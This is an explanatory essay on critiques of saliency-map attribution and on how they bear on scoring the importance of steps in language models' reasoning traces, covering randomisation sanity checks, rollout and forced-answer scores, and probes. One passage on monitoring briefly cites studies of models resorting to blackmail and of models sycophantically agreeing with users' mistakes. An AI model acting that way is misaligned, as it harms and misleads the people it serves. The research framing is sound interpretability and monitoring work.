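# What the critiques of saliency maps teach about scoring the importance of reasoning steps

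## Heatmaps over inputs and scores over reasoning steps

An attribution method scores each part of a machine learning model's input for its influence on one output. The best-known attribution methods for neural networks score every pixel of an image, and people usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Such a heatmap is called a saliency map, as is a heatmap over the words of a text. More recently, mostly since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to the long reasoning that many language models now write before giving a final answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, or trace, and a growing number of methods score each sentence or paragraph of it for its effect on the answer.

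Experiments on vision and language models between 2017 and 2022 showed that many popular saliency methods did not reliably reflect which parts of the input the model had used. Step scores serve much the same purpose as saliency maps, and in both cases there is usually no list of correct scores to check against, so step scores may have the same faults. Whether they do depends largely on how each score works.

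### The simplest saliency maps

For image classifiers the simplest map is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for a network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they motivated it with a linear model. Suppose the score for class $c$ on an image $I$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c .$$

Then the size of each weight in $w_c$ is the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes

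$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Back-propagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, can compute the slopes for every pixel in a single pass. A colour pixel has three slopes, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the class score a lot.

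A common variant multiplies each slope by the value of the input at that point. For a linear model this product, $w_i x_i$, is exactly the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score, and people who debug linear models look at it routinely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, accept gradient times input as a reasonable starting point for deep networks, and then give a one-variable network on which gradients break down:

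$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero. So the gradient is zero, and gradient times input is zero too, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 took the output all the way from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a second input $x'$, the baseline, which stands for the absence of whatever the network looks for. A black image is the usual choice for pictures, and a vector of zeros for the embedding of a word. The method goes in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

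$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the toy network, the distance from $x'=0$ to $x=2$ is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is $1/2$ and $x$ gets a score of $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. This equals $F(x) - F(x')$, as the scores always add up to that difference, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral.

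The baseline is an example of a reference point, which is what a method compares a feature with to measure its importance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that integrated gradients with a black baseline fail to highlight the body of a black object. A pixel that equals its baseline has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so the formula gives it a score of zero.

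### Why people trusted the maps

The gradient map appealed partly because it takes only one backward pass and needs no change to the network. There was also evidence that the maps picked out something real. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to outline objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, used a colour segmentation program to assign the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge with this procedure and got an error of 46.4%, where an image counted as a failure only if all five of the system's guesses missed. The winner's error was 29.9%. But Simonyan and colleagues' network was trained on class labels alone, without boxes or outlines, and it still beat the group's own fully supervised entry from the previous year, which had an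 error of 50.0%.

Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or the side effects of altering the input. They instead specified properties that any attribution method should have. Sensitivity requires that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfy both properties, whereas plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the toy network shows, and several rival methods violate implementation invariance.

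Axioms of this kind rule out some attribution methods but leave more than one. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, gives each feature half. It switches the features on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. Wang and colleagues make the more general point that infinitely many ways of dividing the credit fit, because there is only one prediction but an unknown score for every feature.

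The localisation result shows that bright pixels tend to fall where a person would point, but it doesn't show that the network relied on those pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves note that an object's surroundings, such as the leaf a butterfly is sitting on, can contribute to a prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the people who read it, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents the model's reasoning, the judge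 may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary heatmap system that would pass a user test while being useless as an account of the model. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. Human judgement of an explanation's quality therefore cannot serve as evidence of faithfulness. A person who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Because any explanation is an approximation and a counterexample can nearly always be found, Jacovi and Goldberg would like faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks or between regions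 of the input.

### Reasoning models and the wish to score their steps

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out steps before it answers, is now a standard technique, but why it works is still largely unclear, as Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. Developers of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also train them with reinforcement learning that rewards traces ending in a correct answer, and the traces grow long. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) report that small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family produced dozens of steps per trace, sometimes more than a hundred, with "thinking" mode off, and hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand, with it on.

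Readers don't want to give equal attention to every step of a thousand-step transcript, and the most obvious reason to rank the steps is debugging. If a model gets a problem wrong, or gets it right by a strange route, the steps that changed the outcome are the place to look. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy, 2025) made this case and set the pattern for much of the later work. It found that an intuitive reading of a transcript often fails to pick out the sentences with the largest measured effect.

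A second use is monitoring, which has the most at stake for safety. A company that reads an AI agent's traces for signs of bad intent would want to know whether a sentence stating a motive influenced the action that followed. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in scenarios where models resort to blackmail. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon) looks for the sentences at which a model commits to agreeing with a user's mistaken suggestion.

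Another reason to score steps is to save money. Every step uses computation, so a developer who knew which steps mattered could cut the others. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) is motivated by this aim and by the fact that the usual way of finding the important steps takes hundreds of extra model runs per prompt. Developers can also use step scores in training. Common reinforcement learning methods give the same credit to every token of a successful trace. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization*, object that a filler phrase like "Let me think" then gets the same update as the addition the answer depends on, and they propose to weight tokens by measured importance instead.

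### Scores from forced answers and from rollouts

Let $x$ be the prompt and $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$ the steps of a trace, where a step is the unit that receives one score. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the steps before $a_t$, so that $s_{t+1}$ is $s_t$ followed by $a_t$. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a partial trace to a final answer. Let $y$ be a possible final answer and $y^\ast$ the answer of interest, which may be the correct answer or the original trace's final answer.

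The older approach interrupts the model. At a given point the experimenter closes off the reasoning and makes the model answer at once. If $q(y \mid s)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under this treatment, the forced-answer importance of step $t$ is the change from just before the step to just after it:

$$F_t = q(y^\ast \mid s_{t+1}) - q(y^\ast \mid s_t).$$

This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to do any further reasoning. It measures how much of the answer is already available at each point.

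Bogdan and Macar instead let the model finish. They used 20 traces from ten problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions, with one trace per problem that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of its much larger R1, and they repeated the analysis on an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series. For every sentence, they cut the trace just before it and sampled 100 rollouts, each of which began with a new sentence and continued to a final answer. A trace of 150 sentences would take 15,000 rollouts.

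Let $p(y \mid s)$ be the share of rollouts from $s$ that end in answer $y$. The resampling importance of a step is the distance between the distribution of final answers before it and the distribution after it,

$$R_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_y p(y \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid s_t)}{p(y \mid s_{t+1})}.$$

The measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is large when the second distribution gives little probability to answers that were common under the first. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. If an answer occurs before the step but never after it, KL is infinite, so estimating it from a finite number of rollouts requires smoothing the counts slightly.

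Resampling importance has a weakness when the context leaves the model little choice. If nearly all of the replacement sentences make the same point as the original, the comparison is mostly between the step and itself, and the score comes out small however much rests on the step. Counterfactual importance tries to correct for this by keeping only the rollouts whose replacement means something different:

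$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s_t,\ a'_t \not\approx a_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $a'_t$ is the replacement. A small separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different when the cosine similarity of their vectors (a number that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way) falls below 0.8. The threshold is the median similarity between original and replacement in the study's data, so roughly half of all replacements pass the filter. That is an average over very unequal cases. For some steps fewer than ten of the hundred replacements differ from the original, and the estimate then becomes unreliable. Du and colleagues make the same complaint about situations where the model is nearly deterministic, in which the number of usable samples approaches zero.

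They have two more objections to KL. It has no sign, so a step that rescues the model and a step that derails it can score the same. It also responds to any movement between answers, including movement from one wrong answer to another that leaves the chance of the answer of interest unchanged. Their alternative comes from reinforcement learning. Let the reward be 1 if a rollout ends in $y^\ast$ and 0 otherwise. The value $V(s)$ is the expected reward from a partial trace $s$, which is just the probability that a rollout from $s$ reaches $y^\ast$. $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after the model has committed itself to step $a$. The advantage of the step is the difference:

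$$A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t).$$

A step has a positive advantage if it made $y^\ast$ more likely than the model's average continuation would have. When $y^\ast$ is the correct answer, the advantage measures the step's importance for success. When $y^\ast$ is the original trace's answer, right or wrong, Du and colleagues call it self-advantage, which is better suited to explaining what the model did.

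Since $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of the next partial trace, $V(s_{t+1})$, the advantages of all the steps in a trace add up to the total change in value, $V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_1)$. So advantage, unlike the KL scores, has the completeness property of integrated gradients, with the model's chances before the first step as the baseline.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that this definition can give a logically necessary step an advantage of zero, which some readers will find odd. Suppose a strong model evaluates a logical expression and would get it right from any point in its trace. A step that works out one of the subexpressions is logically necessary, and the model might have gone wrong if it had written something substantially different there. The step's advantage is still zero because the model was going to succeed anyway. They defend the zero as correct because the step adds nothing to what one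 could already predict about the outcome. Someone who wants to know which steps the argument needs will want a different score.

All of these quantities are noisy estimates. Du and colleagues used 50 rollouts at each point. If the true probability is near one half, the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is about 0.10, which is as large as the smallest effect they wanted to count. Testing every step separately would produce dozens of false positives in a long trace. They instead assumed that the value stays flat for a stretch and then jumps, used a standard algorithm to find the jumps, and called a step consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that its advantage exceeded 0.1 in absolute value.

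### Scores without new rollouts

The remaining families do without new rollouts for each step they score, though some of them need rollouts for training. Leave-one-out deletes a step, keeps everything else as it stands, and looks at how far the probability of the answer falls:

$$L_t = P(y^\ast \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_T) - P(y^\ast \mid x, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a_{t+1},\dots,a_T).$$

Khandoga and colleagues use a version of the deletion test that masks a span of the reasoning. Du and colleagues warn that other tokens in the trace can restore what the deletion removed, so the drop can understate the step's effect.

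Some scores use the model's internal computations to measure a step's importance. As a language model produces each new token, its attention mechanism draws on earlier tokens with different weights. A step's score can be the total weight that later text places on it, which Bogdan and Macar compute with a selected set of attention heads. The gradient map can also be applied to reasoning steps, by taking the slope of the answer's probability with respect to the vectors that represent a step's tokens and summing over those tokens.

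A trained probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations at a sentence and predicts how important that sentence is. Duszenko and colleagues used more than 200,000 rollouts on four models to find the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with the user. Linear probes detected those sentences with a balanced accuracy of 74 to 85%. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes for importance in general, to avoid the computation that rollouts require. A language-model judge takes even less work to set up. It is another model that reads the trace and rates the steps. Du and colleagues had judges guess each step's advantage as a number between −1 and 1, and also fine-tuned models as critics for the same job.

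Probes and judges are less direct than the other scores, because these studies use them to predict what rollouts would show and evaluate them by how well they agree with rollouts. Even a perfect probe would therefore reproduce any faults in the rollout score.

### One trace, two rankings

It may not be obvious that the choice between these scores matters much. An invented example shows that it can. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 600 that are divisible by neither 4 nor 6, and the trace has four steps:

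1. Plan: count the multiples of 4 and of 6, then take away the multiples of 12, since those appear in both lists.
2. Computation: 150 + 100 − 50 = 200, and 600 − 200 = 400.
3. Check: 8 numbers in every block of 12 qualify, and 50 × 8 = 400.
4. Answer: 400.

Suppose that before the plan 40% of rollouts reach 400, while most of the rest leave out the overlap and end at 350. The table lists this probability and the others, all invented. The KL column uses two outcomes, 400 and anything else, and assumes 100 rollouts at each point, plus one imaginary rollout added to each outcome. Without that smoothing, the last entry would be infinite.

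| Step | Rollouts reach 400 | Advantage | Resampling importance (KL) | Forced answer is 400 | Forced-answer importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.40 → 0.90 | +0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 → 0.12 | +0.02 |
| Computation | 0.90 → 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.002 | 0.12 → 0.90 | +0.78 |
| Check | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.90 → 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Answer | 0.92 → 1.00 | +0.08 | 0.12 | 0.91 → 1.00 | +0.09 |

Under both rollout scores, the plan matters most and the computation hardly matters. Once the model has accounted for the overlap, it nearly always does the sums correctly, so writing them out changes its final answer little. Forced answering reverses this ranking, because the model has no number to give right after the plan but has one after the computation. Neither ranking is wrong. Both sets of differences satisfy completeness, adding up to 0.60 in one case and 0.90 in the other, so that axiom can't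 decide between them.

The similarity filter raises the plan's score. Suppose 30 of the 100 replacements for the plan also mention the overlap, and 27 of those rollouts reach 400. Only 13 of the other 70 do. Resampling importance compares the 90% after the plan with the 40% across all 100 replacements. Counterfactual importance compares it with the 19% across those 70, and the KL rises from 0.70 to about 1.3. Leave-one-out would probably give the plan a low score, because the computation and the check are still on the page, so deleting the plan should barely change the model's answer.

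Something similar happened in a real trace. Bogdan and Macar asked their model how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first of those bits is a zero. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts that ended correctly fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share jumped because that method leads to the correct answer, 19. Sentence 13 starts the computation that produces the answer but contains none of it, so forcing an answer at that point does not reveal its role. Bogdan and Macar treat this as a reason to prefer rollouts. That is a good argument when the aim is to find turning points, but forced answers are better for finding where in the text the number 19 comes from.

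### How steps differ from pixels

A model writes its own reasoning trace, whereas a classifier is given its image, so step scores have a reference point that pixel scores lack. There is no agreed way to remove a pixel, and the convention of making it black has known drawbacks. A fairly natural replacement for a reasoning step is whatever else the model might have written at that point, which one can get by sampling. Such text is on-policy, while text the model would not have written there, such as a sentence the experimenter made up, is off-policy.

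Changing the second sentence of a trace may change the third entirely, whereas blackening a pixel leaves its neighbours as they were. Anyone who scores a step must therefore decide what to do with the steps after it. Leave-one-out keeps them, rollouts replace them with new ones, and forced answering skips them. Most of the disagreement in the invented example comes from this decision. The dependence between steps also casts doubt on the heatmap format itself. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heatmap explanations assume linearity, meaning that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They do not endorse this assumption even for ordinary text, and it is harder to accept for a computation that exists only because of a plan.

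Generation is also random. A trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same scores every time, but a reasoning model can produce many different traces from the same prompt. Bogdan and Macar therefore insist on studying the distribution of traces. A step that is decisive in one trace may have no equivalent in another.

Macar and colleagues add that traces are discrete and not differentiable, which limits how far the gradient methods carry over. A pixel value halfway between black and grey is a darker grey, but the points on a straight line between a baseline and a reasoning step are vectors that don't correspond to any words. Ordinary gradients also can't be computed through the random choice of a token, so a gradient score on a trace has to treat the written text as fixed. It therefore leaves out any effect a step had by changing what the model wrote next.

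They also list the unit of analysis as an open problem. An image is already divided into pixels, but researchers have to choose where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. Bogdan and Macar use sentences, which are 10 to 30 times fewer than tokens and often contain a single proposition. Du and colleagues split at blank lines. The choice can affect the conclusions. If the plan and the computation in the invented trace had been in one paragraph, that paragraph would have had an advantage of +0.52 and a forced-answer importance of +0.80, and both scores would have ranked it first instead of disagreeing.

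Finally, "faithful" can describe either a trace or a score. A trace is faithful if it correctly explains why the model answered as it did, and a score is faithful if it correctly identifies which parts of the trace affected the answer. A score can be faithful even when the trace is not, because a sentence that gives a false reason may still have a large effect on everything the model writes afterwards, and so deserve a high score.

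## Randomisation tests: does the score depend on the trained model?

A score that is faithful to a model has to depend on that model. If an experimenter replaces the trained network with a useless one and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap was not explaining anything the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases two experiments on this idea, and some widely used saliency methods did badly in both. Neither experiment needs a list of correct scores, so both might also work for checking step scores.

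### Random weights and random labels

To test whether saliency maps depend on the trained weights, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for an image, replaced some of the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again for the same image. In the cascading version, they began with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down until the whole network was random. They also randomised one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged, to see which layers each saliency method depends on. The networks included Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and several small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages.

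They also tested several methods besides the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero wherever the signal passes back through a ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. GradCAM averages the gradient over each feature map in the last convolutional layer and uses the averages as weights for adding the maps together. Guided GradCAM multiplies the results of these two methods, and SmoothGrad averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image.

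"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, using means, variances and covariances. The fourth correlates histograms of the edge directions in the two maps. For calibration, the paper also compared real maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and the average similarity stayed below 0.005 on every measure.

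The gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed along with the weights. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, however much of the network was random. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same picture for a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray as for one with completely random weights.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, but their sizes still followed the image. The sizes followed the image because both methods multiply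 by the input. In an MNIST image the background is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the result.

In the other experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Because the shuffled labels follow no rule, the network has to memorise its images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. A method that produces the same maps for this network as for a properly trained one can't be explaining the relation between images and labels. The gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign. An analyst who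 only looked at the pictures might well have taken them for maps of a working model.

### The edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no model or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation. People tend to find such pictures convincing as explanations because they expect the evidence to lie along an object's outline.

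A very small network shows how the architecture alone can produce edges. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is active and 0 if it isn't. Away from the border, the gradient of the output $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

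For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Across a patch of uniform brightness, these units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes near an edge because the pattern of active units changes there. This happens with both random and trained filters. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that a similar principle applies to deeper networks but didn't prove it.

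### How much a pass or a failure shows

A method can fail the test even if it does depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains a single object, the digit, which is also the correct thing to highlight. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a good method would then give similar maps for the random network and the trained one. ImageNet photographs, which often have one centred object, may cause the same problem. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on.

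Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks on which the maps of a trained and a random network ought to differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of the digit in a random half of the images, and the network had to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, one from a group that included acorns, espressos and gondolas and one from a group that included baboons and payphones. Only the picture from the first group determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures when the network was random and only the relevant one when it was trained. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that an attribution must depend on the model, but they worry that, because both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

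*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a bad method can also do well on these tests. If a method returns pure noise, two of its maps of the same image will differ even when the weights stay the same. Binder and colleagues proved that, if negative covariances are ruled out, the expected SSIM is lowest when the two maps have zero covariance, as two maps of pure noise do. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result. Binder and colleagues also ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the regions that each method scored highest and measuring the fall in the class score. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

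Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them can't make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong activations tend to remain influential too. Suppose that two groups with the same number of activations feed into a neuron with random weights, and that every activation in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group then has at most about a 6% chance of outweighing the stronger. They conclude that researchers should use the test only to find out whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

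So passing, on a suitable task, is necessary for a faithful score but far from sufficient.

The results for images don't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of sentences, then randomised its layers from the top down. The maps from integrated gradients, which had kept the outline of the picture on an image classifier, changed almost completely, with a median cosine similarity to the original near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the way people score words. A word enters the model as a long vector, and its score is the sum of the scores of all the vector's entries. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's structure.

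### Step scores that pass or fail by construction

The corresponding test for a step score is to feed a trace from the trained model to a copy with random weights and score the steps again. The trace has to come from the trained model because a language model with random weights writes gibberish.

Rollout scores and forced-answer scores depend entirely on the model's answers. With random weights, hardly any rollout reaches a sensible answer, whether it starts before or after a step, so there is nothing to attribute. These scores pass the randomisation test by construction, so passing is little evidence of their quality. They are also still vulnerable to noise, because KL divergence is never negative and sampling error therefore inflates the score of a step that does nothing. If there are $k$ possible answers, none very rare, the expected KL between two batches of $n$ rollouts from the same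 point is roughly $(k-1)/n$, or 0.01 with 100 rollouts per batch and two outcomes. The computation step in the previous section's invented trace scored 0.002, less than a step with no effect would score on average. A researcher can estimate this noise floor by drawing two batches of rollouts from one point in the trace and computing the divergence between them.

Leave-one-out also depends on the model, because it uses the model's output, but its scores may not change much when only some layers are randomised. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports that after a network's last layer was re-initialised, leave-one-out scores had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the original scores, compared with 0.30 for the gradient. Given what Binder and colleagues found, this may just mean that leave-one-out is less noisy and that the remaining layers still mattered.

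A language-model judge that reads only the text is the method most like the edge detector. Its score depends only on the trace, so changing the reasoning model's weights can't alter the score unless the trace changes too. If two models wrote the same paragraph and only one of them used it, the judge would rate the paragraph the same for both. Its ratings may still be useful, just as edges often coincide with the evidence. But researchers would have to check this against a score that does depend on the model, and Du and colleagues found that text-only judges miss consequential steps. A critic fine-tuned on rollout results is a less extreme case, because its training labels contain information about the model.

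For attention and gradient scores the outcome is harder to predict. Take the total attention that a step receives from later tokens. In a freshly initialised transformer, attention is usually close to uniform, so the token at position $j$ gives each earlier token a weight of about $1/j$. In a trace of $T$ tokens, a step of $m$ tokens near position $i$ then collects approximately

$$m\,\ln(T/i).$$

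With random weights, the score just measures how long a step is and how early it comes. A trained model's attention scores may also partly reflect length and position, and nobody would notice this by looking at the trained model alone. Bogdan and Macar use "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a small set of sentences. A fair test would select heads again on the randomised model, where some heads will be more concentrated than others by chance.

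The BERT result suggests that gradient scores might pass these tests, but it may not apply to step scores that use only the size of the gradient, because the cancellation that Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe requires signed scores.

### Finding a core of steps by deletion

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used one such score in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* and ran an unusually wide set of controls. They define importance through a core subsequence, a short selection of steps that is still enough to reach the right answer but would not be if any further step were removed.

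A selection $\mathcal{T}$ has to meet two conditions. It is sufficient if the model, given only the question and these steps and made to answer at once, is right in at least four of five samples. Sufficiency alone would allow a core that simply states the answer. The selection must therefore also be attainable, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it. Let PPL be perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is under the model. With $x$ the question, $o$ the full trace and $\sigma y^\ast$ the correct answer stated immediately,

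$$\mathrm{Att}(\mathcal{T}) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\mathcal{T}\mid x)-\mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma y^\ast\mid x)-\mathrm{PPL}(o\mid x)}.$$

The full trace gets a value of 1 and the bare answer a value of 0, and a core needs at least 0.8.

Nikankin and colleagues studied five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, HARP and MATH-500. They kept only problems that a model solved with reasoning and mostly failed without it. They deleted sentences that gave the answer away and cut each trace at the earliest point where it was sufficient and attainable. They dropped a problem if the remaining trace was no longer sufficient without those sentences. This left 726 to 2,430 HARP problems and 114 to 235 MATH-500 problems per model, so the results describe a selected group of traces.

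There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search instead removes one step at a time, keeps the removal if both conditions still hold, and stops when no single removal works. Where it ends up depends on the order in which it tries the steps, and Nikankin and colleagues compared three orders. One uses gradients. The influence of step $s_i$ on a later step $s_j$ is

$$I(s_i,s_j) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \sum_{t\in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\rVert_F ,$$

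where $P_t$ is the probability of token $t$, $E_{s_i}$ contains the input vectors of the tokens in $s_i$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. The search tries the steps with the lowest average influence first. In another version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the trace and ranks the steps. The last order is random. The gradient and Gemini versions also have a preliminary stage, which discards steps that seem to have no direct or indirect influence on the answer.

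The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the shortened trace. Smaller is better.

| Problems | Order of removal | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-14B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Gradient | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Gradient | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
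| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

The gradient order gives the smallest core in nine of the ten cases, but its lead over random order is only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, and random order does better for Olmo on HARP. Deletion in random order already removes between 67% and 78% of the steps, so the gradient is not needed to show that about three quarters of them can be removed. Gemini's order is worse than random in every case.

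Beating a random order shows that the gradient ranking contains some useful information, but not that the information comes from the trained weights. The norm in the formula discards signs and grows with the number of tokens, so a step with four times as many equally sensitive tokens gets twice the influence. A gradient ranking from a randomised network might therefore put short steps first, and that alone might beat a random order. Nikankin and colleagues don't report a comparison with a randomised network. They did try gradient times input and integrated gradients on MATH-500, and found cores of similar size.

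### Probes that predict importance

They then trained probes to recognise important steps from the model's activations. Steps in the final core counted as important, and steps discarded at the preliminary stage counted as removable. They left out everything in between, which makes the task easier. Each probe was a small two-layer network that took a step's activations from all layers, averaged over its tokens. With equal numbers of both kinds of step, guessing would give 50% accuracy. The probes reached 80.0 to 83.8% across the ten combinations of model and dataset. A language model's activations at a step contain no information from later text, so the probes predicted a step's importance before the model had written anything that might rely on it.

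This could have been circular, because gradients helped produce the labels and the gradients and activations came from the same model. Nikankin and colleagues checked by training probes on labels from the random-order search. Accuracy was 79.6 to 82.6% on HARP and 74.9 to 80.1% on MATH-500, so the gradient ranking can't be the main source of the signal. With completely random labels, accuracy fell to 50%.

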